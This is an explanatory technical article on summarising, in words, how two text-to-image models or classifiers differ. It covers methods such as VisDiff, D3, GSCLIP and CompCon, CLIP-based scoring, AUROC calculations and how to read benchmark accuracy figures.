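# Captions and vision-language summaries as explanations of how two image models differ

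## What it means to explain a difference between two image models in words

A difference summary is a short text, or a list of phrases, that states what is more often true of one image model's pictures than of another's. Suppose two text-to-image models, A and B, receive the same thousand prompts and return one picture for each. A product team needs to know how B's pictures differ from A's, but nobody is going to look carefully through all 2,000. Software can do so instead and return lines such as "vibrant colours" or "white borders". In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define this task for two sets of images and call it set difference captioning. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) had already posed the problem for two collections of text, because finding a new pattern can mean scanning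 thousands of examples, more than a person can manage.

The task also applies to classifiers, which assign labels to images. Classifiers don't generate images, so the two sets have to come from their mistakes. Dunlap and colleagues put the images that the first classifier labelled correctly and the second labelled incorrectly into one set, and all the remaining images into the other. The difference between the sets then shows what kind of image the first classifier labels better.

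### The models and the similarity score

A text-to-image model generates a picture to match a written prompt. Most models start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run. A single pair of pictures is therefore weak evidence of how two models differ. If model B's picture has a red umbrella and model A's doesn't, the random noise may be the reason.

A captioner describes one image at a time, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph, without comparing it to another image. Later steps that work only from captions cannot recover what the captions leave out.

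A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Modern VLMs join an image encoder to a language model, as Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*. They also accept many images in one query, so a user can give a VLM pictures from both image models and ask how the two sets differ.

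A language model takes text and returns text, so it has no access to the images' pixels. In this work it compares captions and describes the differences, and it often also serves as the judge, grading a proposed difference against a known true one.

CLIP is a model that turns an image or a phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Its developers trained it on pairs of images and texts, so that a picture and a phrase that fit each other get arrows pointing in similar directions. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. With u for the image's embedding and v for the phrase's:

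similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A similarity score is a matter of degree, so a score for "white border" does not establish whether a picture has one. A user must either choose a threshold or compare the scores across the two sets. Dunlap and colleagues report that minor changes in wording can shift the score significantly.

Systems most often combine these parts by having a proposer suggest candidate differences from a small sample and a ranker score each one on all the images.

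### Why words, and what the alternatives give

The obvious alternative to describing the difference in words is to show a grid of pictures. A grid keeps details that a description would lose, but it holds few images and leaves the reader to find the pattern. Suppose 12% of B's pictures show wet pavement, against 2% of A's. A grid with twenty pictures from each model will contain two or three pictures of wet pavement from B and probably none from A, a difference most people would miss.

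A single distance score uses all the images but doesn't describe how they differ. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), for instance, measures how far apart two sets of images lie in an embedding space, and developers use it to rate image quality. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) argue that such quality scores measure how well a model performs but often miss what it has learned. Two models can have similar scores even if one depicts "ancient" as the Stone Age and the other as Rome.

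One can also write a list of attributes in advance and count them, but this only finds differences that are on the list. When Dunlap and colleagues compared versions 1 and 2 of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, their system VisDiff returned, among other phrases, one about artworks on stands or in frames. They then used an edge detector to search for long, thick, straight white lines, and found them in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's. Nobody had reported these white borders before, and few people would probably have put them on a checklist. There is some evidence from language models too. In *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), a language model discovered traits on which two chatbots differ, and these predicted users' preferences better than a ready-made list of ten common traits.

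Words are also quick to read and easy to search. The VisDiff paper compares two image datasets separately for each of 1,000 object classes. A thousand short descriptions can go into a spreadsheet, which is much more useful than a thousand grids of images.

A useful description of a set of images requires a reference set, because the comparison determines which properties are worth mentioning. Truetsch and colleagues point out that a description of one large image collection on its own is either trivial ("there are cars") or too long to use, since the list of things one could mention is endless.

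### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that "model B makes more vibrant images" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest reading of "B's images are more vibrant" is that this is true of the 2,000 images in the sample, which can be settled by measuring them. A stronger reading is that B's images will also be more vibrant on prompts nobody has tried yet. Testing this requires fresh prompts, because a phrase chosen because it fits one sample will tend to fit that sample better than the next. To guard against this, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, find differences using one half of each text collection and check them on the other. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do much the same for pairs of language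 models, with 1,000 prompts for discovery and another 500 for testing.

The Stable Diffusion comparison supports both readings, though the effect is modest. The VisDiff team found the phrase on one prompt collection, PartiPrompts, where average colour saturation was 112.61 for version 2 and 110.45 for version 1. On a second collection, DiffusionDB, the figures were 97.96 and 93.49. Version 2 was therefore more saturated on both, but the phrase alone doesn't indicate by how much, and the gaps of about 2% and 5% are much smaller than most people would expect on hearing "vibrant".

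On the strongest reading, model B has learned to associate prompts, or some kinds of prompts, with vivid colour. Counting more pictures does not establish this, because the pictures depend on the settings as well as the model. The VisDiff team gave both versions of Stable Diffusion the same long negative prompt, a list of things to avoid that included "blurry" and "low quality". Version 2 may be more vivid by default, or it may respond more strongly to that list. The published comparison does not separate these two possibilities, and the difference matters to a user who never writes negative prompts.

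A model can also learn something that does not show in the outputs being compared, and a summary of those outputs will then miss it. Kempf and colleagues compared a language model with a version whose developers had trained it further to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of their two methods found the assumption. Few of the thousand prompts could have brought it out, and even on those it appeared rarely.

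### Five faults, on one invented pair of image sets

A summary can go wrong in five ways that are easy to run together. An invented example keeps them apart. Models A and B each draw one picture for the same 1,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 200 ask for a portrait and 200 for a street scene. Someone has gone through all the images by hand and counted:

| Attribute | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
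| White border | all 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Warm orange light | 200 portraits | 40 | 160 |
| Wet pavement | 200 street scenes | 20 | 120 |
| Water of any kind | 200 street scenes | 50 | 150 |
| At least one person | all 1,000 | 350 | 350 |

Outside the portraits, warm light is equally common in both sets. The street scenes are all in grey daylight and the portraits never show the ground, so no image has both warm light and wet pavement.

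Zhong and colleagues supply a way to score a phrase. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that phrase h is true of item x; they estimate it by asking three people and averaging. The validity of h as a statement about B is then

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over B's images − average of T(h, x) over A's images

A phrase is *false* if V is zero or negative. "More people" is false here, since 350 minus 350 is zero. The phrase is still a fair description of B, because people appear in many of its pictures, but it doesn't correctly state the difference.

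A phrase is *coarse* if it is true but names a broader category than the one that differs. "Water in street scenes" is coarse because only wet pavement differs between the two sets. Rivers and fountains are equally common in both, but a reader would expect fountains to differ too. V is the same for the coarse phrase and the more precise one. "Wet pavement in street scenes" scores (120 − 20)/1,000 = 0.10, and "water in street scenes" scores (150 − 50)/1,000 = 0.10.

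A phrase is *vague* if there is no clear test of whether a given image fits it. "A more polished feel" is vague. Such a phrase can't be judged true or false, because T has no settled value and so neither does V. Dunlap and colleagues measure vagueness in VibeCheck by checking whether evaluators agree. They call a trait well-defined if several evaluators agree on which of two outputs has more of it, and they discard traits for which Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) falls below 0.2, which is a low threshold. Evaluators can also agree because they share an association, so agreement is necessary for a phrase to be clear but doesn't prove that it is.

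A phrase is *merged* if it covers several attributes, or several kinds of prompt, on which the models differ separately. "The glow of an evening after rain" merges the warm portraits with the wet streets, suggesting a single kind of picture that B never produced. If evaluators require both attributes, its score V is 0. If they accept either one, V is 0.12 for the portraits plus 0.10 for the streets, or 0.22, which is higher than the score of either accurate phrase.

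A difference is *missing* if it is real and bears on the question, but no phrase in the summary names it. For example, a summary might list warm portraits and wet streets but leave out white borders. Checking whether each phrase is true cannot reveal the omission, because the fault lies in the list as a whole. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation, which can grade the differences a method finds but cannot show whether the method missed others.

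Phrases can also be too narrow. In one VisDiff test, the true difference was between birds and airplanes, and "images of seagulls in flight" outscored "birds in flight". The seagull phrase is true but incomplete, and the birds it leaves out count as missing. Whether a phrase is too narrow or too broad matters when reading VisDiff's accuracy figures, because its judge gives half a mark in either case. A phrase can also have more than one fault. For example, "a moodier atmosphere" would be both vague and merged.

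### True, specific, and silent about the larger difference

Suppose the whole summary is "wet pavement in street scenes". It is true, names the right category, and covers one attribute, and anyone can check it against a picture. But it omits the white borders, whose V is 0.25 against 0.10. A team that relied on this summary would not expect the borders, which appear on nearly a third of its images.

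Dunlap and colleagues compared the "dining table" photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, with those in its later re-creation, ImageNetV2. "Birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the two sets better. Someone who heard only the first description would think of cakes and balloons and miss a shift towards posed snapshots that goes well beyond birthdays.

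The size of a difference depends on which prompts are counted, so a summary need not always lead with the difference that is largest overall. Over all 1,000 prompts, the border has the larger gap, at 25 points. Among the 200 street scenes, wet pavement goes from 10% to 60%, a gap of 50 points, while the border's gap is still 25 if it is spread evenly over the prompts. Some real differences are also concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. In the comparison by Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, one model put flames into pictures for prompts about strong emotion and the other did not. Their system therefore keeps any attribute that scores clearly above zero and does not try to push the score towards 1.

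The size of a difference also depends on the reader's question. Zhong and colleagues built test problems in which two text collections differ completely in language, one English and one French, and less completely in topic. The answer "is in English" is true and specific, and it describes the largest difference, but they mark it wrong because the question was about topic. So a reader can judge whether a summary has left out something important only against a stated question and set of prompts. For a team that only asks for street scenes, the one-line summary named the bigger difference, though it still omits the border.

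## How captions and vision-language models produce a summary of differences

When Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiff in December 2023, no model could reliably reason about thousands of images at once. VisDiff therefore splits the job between a proposer, which suggests differences, and a ranker, which scores them. The proposer can make plenty of mistakes because the ranker can still move bad candidates down the list. But the ranker can't score a difference that the proposer never suggested, so that difference will be missing from the summary.

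### The forerunners: D3, D5 and GSCLIP

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* introduced the split for comparing collections of text, in a system that later papers call D3. Its proposer is GPT-3, a language model that could process only about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The prompt could therefore fit only five texts from each collection, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" for GPT-3 to complete.

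Five texts can easily be unrepresentative, so D3 trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart and favours texts it classifies with high confidence. It draws ten random samples from the most confident 5% of texts, ten from the most confident 20% and ten from all of them. GPT-3 completes the sentence twice for each sample, which makes 60 candidates. GPT-3 tended to write two claims at once, such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", so D3 cuts each completion off at the first comma or full stop, leaving a single claim to check.

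A question-answering model does the checking. It receives one text from each collection and answers yes or no to a question such as whether text A is more positive. A model that leans towards "yes" would flatter every candidate, so D3 repeats the question with the texts swapped. With V = 1 for yes and V = 0 for no, the score of phrase s on one pair of texts is

½ × (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

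A yes followed by a no scores 1, a no followed by a yes scores 0, and two identical answers score ½. D3 averages these scores over 400 random pairs and returns the five phrases with the highest averages. The average estimates how often a text from one collection fits the phrase better than a text from the other. VisDiff's AUROC measures the same thing for images.

D5, the later system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps this design and adds the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. For example, a user who wants to know how topics differ can steer the proposer away from reporting that one collection is in French.

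*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) applied the idea to images, but its proposer does not see them. Some of its candidates come from templates that a program fills with the dataset's own labels, giving phrases like "a photo of a male with black hair". The rest come from GPT-2, an early language model, which completes openings such as "a photo of a cat that is". GPT-2 is given the object's name but no information from the images, so it writes phrases that are likely for cats in general. The method keeps up to 3,700 candidates per object and relies on at least one of them describing the actual difference. This is reasonable for indoor versus outdoor cats, but risky for an unusual difference such as a white border, which GPT-2 is unlikely to mention.

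To score a phrase, GSCLIP pairs it with its opposite, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass", and subtracts one CLIP embedding from the other to get a vector that points roughly from no grass to grass. It computes how far each image lies along this vector, drops the sign, and runs a t-test on the two sets of numbers. GSCLIP ranks phrases by the p-value, which indicates whether the sets differ in grass but not which set has more, and someone comparing two image models needs to know that. Zhu and colleagues also ignore the direction of the difference when they judge a phrase, accepting it as correct if it names the label of either set.

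### VisDiff step by step

VisDiff brings the images back into the proposal step as captions. It draws 20 images at random from each set, rather than favoring clear cases as D3 does. BLIP-2 captions each image using the prompt "Describe this image in detail". The captions average only 41 characters, roughly the length of "a woman in white riding a grey horse".

GPT-4 then receives the 40 captions, each labeled Group A or Group B, and lists ten concepts more likely to be true of Group A. It never receives the pictures. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) illustrates this step with two sets of horse pictures. The Group A captions mention a rodeo and a group of jockeys racing on a grassy field, while the Group B captions mention a woman in white and an equestrian competition. GPT-4's candidates include "multiple jockeys" and "horse racing events".

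VisDiff repeats this for three rounds with fresh samples and pools the results, giving up to 30 candidates. Dunlap and colleagues chose the numbers of rounds and captions through trials on 50 difficult pairs of image sets. Extra rounds helped, but with diminishing returns after three. Extra captions improved the results up to 20 and worsened them beyond that, which they attribute to language models missing material in the middle of a long prompt.

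A sample of 20 can easily miss a difference. In the invented comparison, 12% of B's pictures show wet pavement, so about one round in thirteen contains no such picture from B. When the sample does include some, the difference is reported only if BLIP-2 mentions the pavement within its 41 characters and GPT-4 treats two or three captions out of 20 as a pattern. The white border is more common, appearing in about six pictures out of 20, but a captioner may well leave it out every time.

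The ranker computes the CLIP similarity between every candidate phrase and every image. For each phrase, it runs a t-test on the scores of the two sets, drops the phrase if the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level, and sorts the remaining phrases by AUROC. In Dunlap's example, the horse phrases score between 0.70 and 0.91. The list covers only what is more common in set A, so one has to swap the sets and run VisDiff again to find what is more common in set B.

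### The AUROC by hand, and what the t-test adds

Suppose CLIP gives the phrase "wet pavement" these similarities for three images from each set:

- Set A: 0.31, 0.29, 0.24
- Set B: 0.27, 0.22, 0.20

The AUROC is the share of A–B pairs in which A's image has the higher score. There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. A's images at 0.31 and 0.29 score higher than all three of B's. A's image at 0.24 scores higher than B's images at 0.22 and 0.20 but lower than the one at 0.27. A's image therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

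The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 8 out of 9 if the 0.31 were 0.90. Dunlap and colleagues say outliers in the similarity scores cause cases like the one where "images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than "birds in flight". But a single extreme score can't change an AUROC much, so the cause is probably how CLIP scores the two phrases across many images.

An AUROC of 0.89 from six images is also weak evidence. The t-test checks for this by estimating how likely a gap at least this large between the averages would be if the true averages were equal. Here the averages are 0.28 and 0.23, and the p-value is about 0.16, so VisDiff would discard the phrase. With 100 images per set and the same averages and spread, the phrase would pass easily.

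The test has the opposite weakness on large sets. With 10,000 images per set and the same spread, a gap of 0.002 between the averages is significant even though the AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than chance. And since VisDiff tests up to 30 candidates, one or two can pass by luck even if none names a real difference. The AUROC of any phrase that passes the filter still needs to be checked.

What counts as a high AUROC depends on how common the attribute is. For a detector that only answers yes or no, with ties counting as half, the AUROC works out at

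AUROC = ½ + V/2

where V is the difference in frequency defined earlier. In the invented comparison the white border has V = 0.25, so even a flawless detector would give it only 0.625, and wet pavement would get 0.55. A score in the low 0.6s can therefore belong to a real and quite visible difference. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two versions of Stable Diffusion, "vibrant colors" scored 0.72, and the phrase about artworks on stands or in frames, which led them to the white borders, scored 0.64.

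### Two other proposers

Dunlap and colleagues tried three ways to get candidate differences from the 40 sampled images. One uses captions, and another gives the images directly to a VLM. For the second, they arrange all 40 in a single picture with four rows and ten columns, set A in the top two rows and set B in the bottom two, and ask for differences between the groups. They tried this with LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, and with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. This method doesn't depend on captions, but the images have to be shrunk to fit the grid. If the VLM accepts an image 1,000 pixels wide, each column gets 100 pixels. A person on a horse is still recognizable at that size, but a thin border or the surface of a road may not be. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that this loss of detail explains why the grid did worse on subtle differences.

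The remaining proposer uses image embeddings instead of captions or pictures. It computes the average embedding of the 20 images from A, subtracts the average for B, and passes the result to BLIP-2's language model, which turns it into a phrase. For example, "clipart of an image" minus "an image" should leave "clipart". This works when only one set has a property that the other lacks, but it works badly when both do, because a difference like "cat" minus "dog" doesn't correspond to any picture. Averaging also discards information about which properties occurred together in one image.

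Dunlap's thesis lists the phrases all three proposers produced when comparing images of people practising yoga in the mountains with images of people meditating there. The caption proposer's five best phrases had AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.87. Four mention yoga, and the other is "Handstand poses in nature". The grid proposer gave "Yoga poses" (0.86) and "People doing yoga" (0.80), followed by the less specific "Group activities" (0.60) and "Outdoor activities" (0.58). The embedding proposer's best phrase was "a woman is standing with her arm up on a table" (0.79), and its list also included "the fenty handbag in white" (0.66).

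The white handbag phrase scored slightly higher than the Stable Diffusion phrase about artworks in frames, though it is hard to believe that white handbags separate yoga from meditation. CLIP similarity responds to whatever a phrase shares with the pictures, so an AUROC in the 0.6s neither confirms nor rules out a phrase. The phrase about frames became convincing only with the edge detector's count. The two grid phrases about yoga are another reason for caution, since they mean nearly the same thing but their scores differ by 0.06.

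### Three ways to rank

The two alternatives to CLIP similarity both use yes-or-no answers. In the image-based ranker, LLaVA-1.5 answers whether each image contains the candidate. In the caption-based ranker, the language model Vicuna answers the same question from the caption alone, so it misses anything the captioner left out. Both rankers score a candidate as the share of yes answers for A minus the share for B, which is V with a model in place of the human raters.

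Surprisingly, the CLIP ranker, which uses a similarity score, gave better results than either ranker that uses direct questions. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the score's continuous scale. If the candidate is "vibrant colours", a model that must answer yes or no may answer yes for most pictures in both sets, which hides the difference. A similarity score can still be higher for the set that is somewhat more vibrant.

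CLIP also needs less computation. For 30 candidate phrases and 2,000 images, the question-based rankers need 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 answers. CLIP needs 2,030 embeddings, one for each image and each phrase, followed by simple arithmetic. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions with the CLIP ranker, which was the most accurate combination on their hardest test cases and cheaper than GPT-4V.

### Two generators, two classifiers

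When two text-to-image models, A and B, receive the same prompts, every picture from one has a counterpart from the other, unlike pictures in two arbitrary collections. If VisDiff ignored this pairing, A's 20 sampled pictures might include four cats and B's none, simply because the samples came from different prompts. For the Stable Diffusion comparison, Dunlap and colleagues therefore sampled images that share prompts and put each prompt above its pair of captions. They also switched the captioner from BLIP-2 to LLaVA-1.5, whose captions average 391 characters, to get more detail.

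In one example, the prompt is "red apples on a tree with green leaves". The caption for one model's image describes nine apples, some of them ripe, while the caption for the other model's image mentions red and green apples of different sizes. GPT-4 could work out from the captions alone that the apples differ, but it needs the prompt to tell that green apples depart from the request.

The pairing affects only the proposal step. Dunlap and colleagues describe changes only to the sampling and the GPT-4 prompt, so the AUROC still compares every picture from one model with every picture from the other, regardless of prompt. If the six scores from before come from three prompts, paired in order as 0.31 against 0.27, 0.29 against 0.22, and 0.24 against 0.20, model A scores higher in all three comparisons. The one pair in which it scored lower, 0.24 against 0.27, compares pictures from different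 prompts. In real data, a prompt for a beach and a prompt for a library produce very different scores for "wet pavement", so such mismatched pairs can hide a difference that is consistent within each prompt.

When two classifiers are compared, an image has no counterpart in the other set, since each image falls into only one of the two sets. Dunlap and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, with a CLIP model that assigns labels by matching images to class names. They took the 100 classes in which CLIP had the largest lead. Set A contained the images from those classes that only CLIP got right, and set B contained the rest. One of the top phrases was "people interacting with objects".

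The makeup of set B makes this result harder to interpret. Set A contains only images that ResNet got wrong, while B includes all the images that both classifiers got right. A phrase can therefore separate the sets because it describes images that are hard for ResNet, whether or not CLIP is especially good at them. Another comparison by Dunlap and colleagues suggests that this may have happened, because "people interacting with objects" came up again when they looked only at the mistakes of two ResNet models. Comparing the images that only CLIP got right with those that both classifiers got wrong would be a better test of what CLIP adds.

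### CompCon: which attribute, and for which prompts

VisDiff returns phrases that hold on average across all prompts. Dunlap points out that with generative models, one also wants to know which inputs trigger a difference. In September 2025, Dunlap and colleagues published CompCon (Comparing Concepts), which pairs a visual attribute with a description of the prompts that bring it out. They ran it on PixArt and SDXL-Lightning, two openly available text-to-image models. One pair links wet streets in PixArt's pictures to prompts about bleak, empty cities.

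CompCon starts its search for attributes with a batch of 50 prompts. Each model generates three images per prompt, and CompCon arranges the six in a grid with one row per model. GPT-4o, which serves as the VLM, receives the grid and the prompt but no captions, and lists what appears more in one row than in the other. VisDiff's grid is larger, with 40 images.

The price is that GPT-4o never compares one prompt's pictures with another's. With three pictures per model, many of the attributes on its lists will be accidents of the random noise. CompCon therefore tests every attribute on the full set of starting prompts, using CLIP similarity and two thresholds. Write s₁ for the similarity between the attribute and model 1's picture, and s₂ for the similarity with model 2's picture for the same prompt. The divergence score is

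z = 1[s₁ > t] × 1[s₁ − s₂ > δ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. So z is 1 only if model 1's picture fits the attribute well enough (threshold t) and fits it clearly better than model 2's picture does (threshold δ). With t = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, some invented cases come out as follows:

| s₁ | s₂ | s₁ above 0.2? | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.20 | yes | 0.07 | 1 |
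| 0.27 | 0.23 | yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.08 | no | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | yes | 0.06 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which doesn't require s₂ to be low. Model 2's picture also scores above 0.2, so by that standard both pictures contain the attribute, but the prompt still counts as diverging. Dunlap and colleagues report errors of this kind, such as a prompt that CLIP marked as diverging on "formal attire" although both pictures showed it. CLIP also marked a prompt as diverging on "glowing red eyes" when neither picture had them.

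When each prompt has several pictures, the prompt counts as diverging if most of the comparisons do. An attribute's overall score is the average of z over the starting prompts, so an attribute that diverges on 60 of 400 prompts scores 0.15, or 15%. Dunlap and colleagues inserted random attributes into the procedure to test whether it picks up chance differences. None of the random attributes scored above 1%, compared with 15% for real ones. Finally, a language model merges near-duplicates such as "flames" and "fire".

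CompCon compares pictures that share a prompt, so it avoids the mismatched pairs that can add noise to VisDiff's AUROC. But its hard threshold can miss small, consistent differences. In the three paired comparisons above, model A's picture had the higher score every time, by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.04. Only the second difference exceeds δ = 0.05, so the CompCon score is 1 in 3. A model that makes every picture slightly more saturated could score close to zero. CompCon probably suits attributes that are either present or absent, like flames, better than small shifts across all the pictures.

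Setting the thresholds takes some judgement. Dunlap and colleagues set t to 0 when CompCon searches for attributes, which filters out almost nothing because CLIP similarities between pictures and phrases are rarely negative. On their benchmark they use 0.2. When comparing real models, they set both thresholds by hand after inspecting the prompts that CompCon had marked as diverging.

### The search for the triggering prompts

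Once it has an attribute, CompCon looks for a description of the prompts that trigger it. Dunlap and colleagues call the procedure an evolutionary search, because it keeps varying a description and scoring the result:

1. CompCon sorts the starting prompts into those that diverge on the attribute and those that don't.
2. GPT-4o receives 25 prompts of each kind, without any pictures, and describes what the diverging prompts share.
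3. GPT-4o writes 25 new prompts that fit this description but don't mention the attribute.
4. Both image models draw pictures for the new prompts, and CompCon applies the two thresholds again. The share of new prompts that diverge is the description's score.
5. The new prompts join the old ones, and the cycle starts again from step 2, with extra weight on the newest prompts.

At the end, CompCon returns the description with the highest score. One variant retrieves the prompts closest to the description from an existing collection instead of writing new ones.

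For wet streets, the first description was about art styles combined with adjectives such as "sad" and "weird", and only 2 of the 25 new prompts (8%) diverged. The final description was about bleakness and desolation in urban settings, and 13 of 25 (52%) diverged. The increase is too large to be chance, but with only 25 prompts, the 52% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and picking the best of several rounds pushes it up a little.

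The score also doesn't fall if a description leaves out most of the prompts that trigger the attribute, even though Dunlap and colleagues want a description that covers all of them. The share in step 4 measures only how many of the prompts written from the description diverge, so "A lonely robot in an empty city square" might score very well and still be a poor account of when PixArt draws wet streets.

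In step 3, GPT-4o writes the new prompts in the same conversation in which it received the old ones, because this made the search more likely to succeed. It can therefore copy features of the old prompts that the description doesn't mention. In one run, most of the new prompts paired an emotion with an object by alliteration ("horrified hamburger", "nervous notebook"), but the description mentioned only the emotions and the objects. The score therefore measured the combined effect of the description and the alliteration. Separating the two would require new prompts from someone who had only the description.

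Dunlap and colleagues put the cost of the search for attributes at about 50 cents in model fees, and each later round at about 2 cents per attribute. Time is a tighter limit than money. Each round takes around five minutes, so CompCon drops an attribute if no description has scored above 0.1 after five rounds. They found that longer runs rarely helped in such cases.

### What the model that writes the words receives

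In VisDiff's standard design, the model that writes the summary receives no images, but in the grid variant it receives them at a much reduced size. CompCon gives images to its summarizing model only when searching for attributes.

| Design | What writes the phrases | What it receives | What scores the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | GPT-3 | Five original texts from each collection | A question-answering model, on 400 pairs of texts |
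| GSCLIP | Templates and GPT-2 | Dataset labels or an object's name, no images | CLIP embeddings and a t-test, on all images |
| VisDiff, standard | GPT-4 | 20 short captions per set in each round | CLIP similarity, AUROC and a t-test, on all images |
| VisDiff, two generators | GPT-4 | Longer captions in pairs, with the shared prompt | As above |
| VisDiff, grid | LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V | 40 shrunken images in one picture | As above |
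| VisDiff, embedding | BLIP-2's language model | One embedding, the difference between two averages | As above |
| CompCon, attributes | GPT-4o | Six images in one grid, with their prompt | CLIP similarity with two thresholds, prompt by prompt |
| CompCon, prompt descriptions | GPT-4o | 25 diverging and 25 other prompts, no images | The share of new prompts that diverge |

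## Accuracy: how often the summary names the true difference

Nobody knows in advance how two real image models differ, so a summary of their differences can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers instead start with a phrase describing a difference, gather two sets of images that differ in that way, and test whether a system can identify the difference from the images. They compare the system's answer with the original phrase.

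### VisDiffBench and its answer key

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on VisDiffBench, their own benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two short descriptions, such as "Dogs playing in a park" and "Cats playing in a park", and the team collected the top 100 Bing image results for each. They sorted these pairs into three difficulty levels of 50 each. An easy pair shows different kinds of things, like dogs and cats. A medium pair needs a finer distinction, such as SUVs and sedans. A hard pair might be sushi topped with salmon and sushi topped with tuna, or men wearing Rolex watches and men wearing Omegas.

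The remaining 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions of the same classes, with 500 images per set. In 14 pairs, the altered set contains renditions such as sketches, tattoos or origami. In the other 23, it contains synthetic images that add a colour, a setting or a condition like fog or dusk.

Some of the hard pairs differ in ways that are barely visible, such as orchestras playing Baroque versus Classical music, or glasses of Merlot versus Cabernet Sauvignon. Different search terms don't guarantee that the pictures differ, so three annotators checked every pair. On average, they accepted 96% of the answers as correct and 93% as the best description of the difference. For the other 7% or so, an annotator would have chosen a different description, and a system that gave that description could lose marks.

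### What a score of 0.61 means

GPT-4 compares each proposed phrase with the correct answer and scores it 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Its instructions define a partial match as a phrase that is more true of set A but broader or narrower than the correct answer. For example, if the answer is "dogs in the snow", both "animals in the snow" and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" score 0.5.

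Acc@1 is the average mark of the phrase that a system ranks first, while Acc@5 uses the best mark among its first five phrases. If five phrases earn 0, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, the list counts as 0 towards Acc@1 and 1 towards Acc@5, with no penalty in Acc@5 for the three phrases that earned 0. Someone with such a list for two real models would have no answer key to show which phrase to believe.

VisDiff scored 0.61 and 0.80 on the hard pairs. In their introduction, Dunlap and colleagues write that it "accurately identifies 61% and 80% of differences", but the scores don't support this because they include half marks for partial matches. A score of 0.60 on 100 pairs could mean 60 full matches and 40 failures, or 20 full matches and 80 partial ones.

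The possible range is easy to work out. Let f be the share of pairs with a full mark, h the share with a half mark and s the score. Then s = f + h/2, and f + h can't exceed 1. Together these give

2s − 1 ≤ f ≤ s

with 0 as the lower limit if 2s − 1 is negative. For VisDiff the limits are:

| Level | Acc@1 | Full matches, first phrase | Acc@5 | Full matches, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 76% to 88% | 0.99 | 98% to 99% |
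| Medium | 0.75 | 50% to 75% | 0.86 | 72% to 86% |
| Hard | 0.61 | 22% to 61% | 0.80 | 60% to 80% |

The published averages don't narrow these ranges. This hardly matters for easy pairs, but on hard pairs VisDiff's first phrase may have been exactly right in anywhere from just over one in five cases to three in five.

### Captions against direct viewing in 2023

The scores below describe models from 2023, and newer ones have long since replaced all of them. Each cell gives Acc@1 followed by Acc@5.

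| Proposer | Ranker | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| Image grid (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Embeddings (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
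| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about images (LLaVA-1.5) | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about captions (Vicuna) | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |

The caption proposer beats the embeddings and LLaVA-1.5 given the grid by a large margin, but it does not beat GPT-4V that way, although Dunlap and colleagues write that it beats the alternatives "by a large margin across all subsets". In the eight comparisons in the first two rows, GPT-4V scores higher in four, captions score higher in three, and one is a tie. GPT-4V's lead on easy pairs (0.95 against 0.88) is larger than the captions' lead on hard ones (0.61 against 0.57). Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4V did better on the easy pairs.

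The results on the hard pairs are the best argument for captions, but a weak one. A gap of 0.04 over 50 pairs is equivalent to full marks on two pairs. The same configuration that scored 0.61 here averaged 0.63 over three runs in another of the paper's experiments, so random sampling alone can shift the score by about 0.02.

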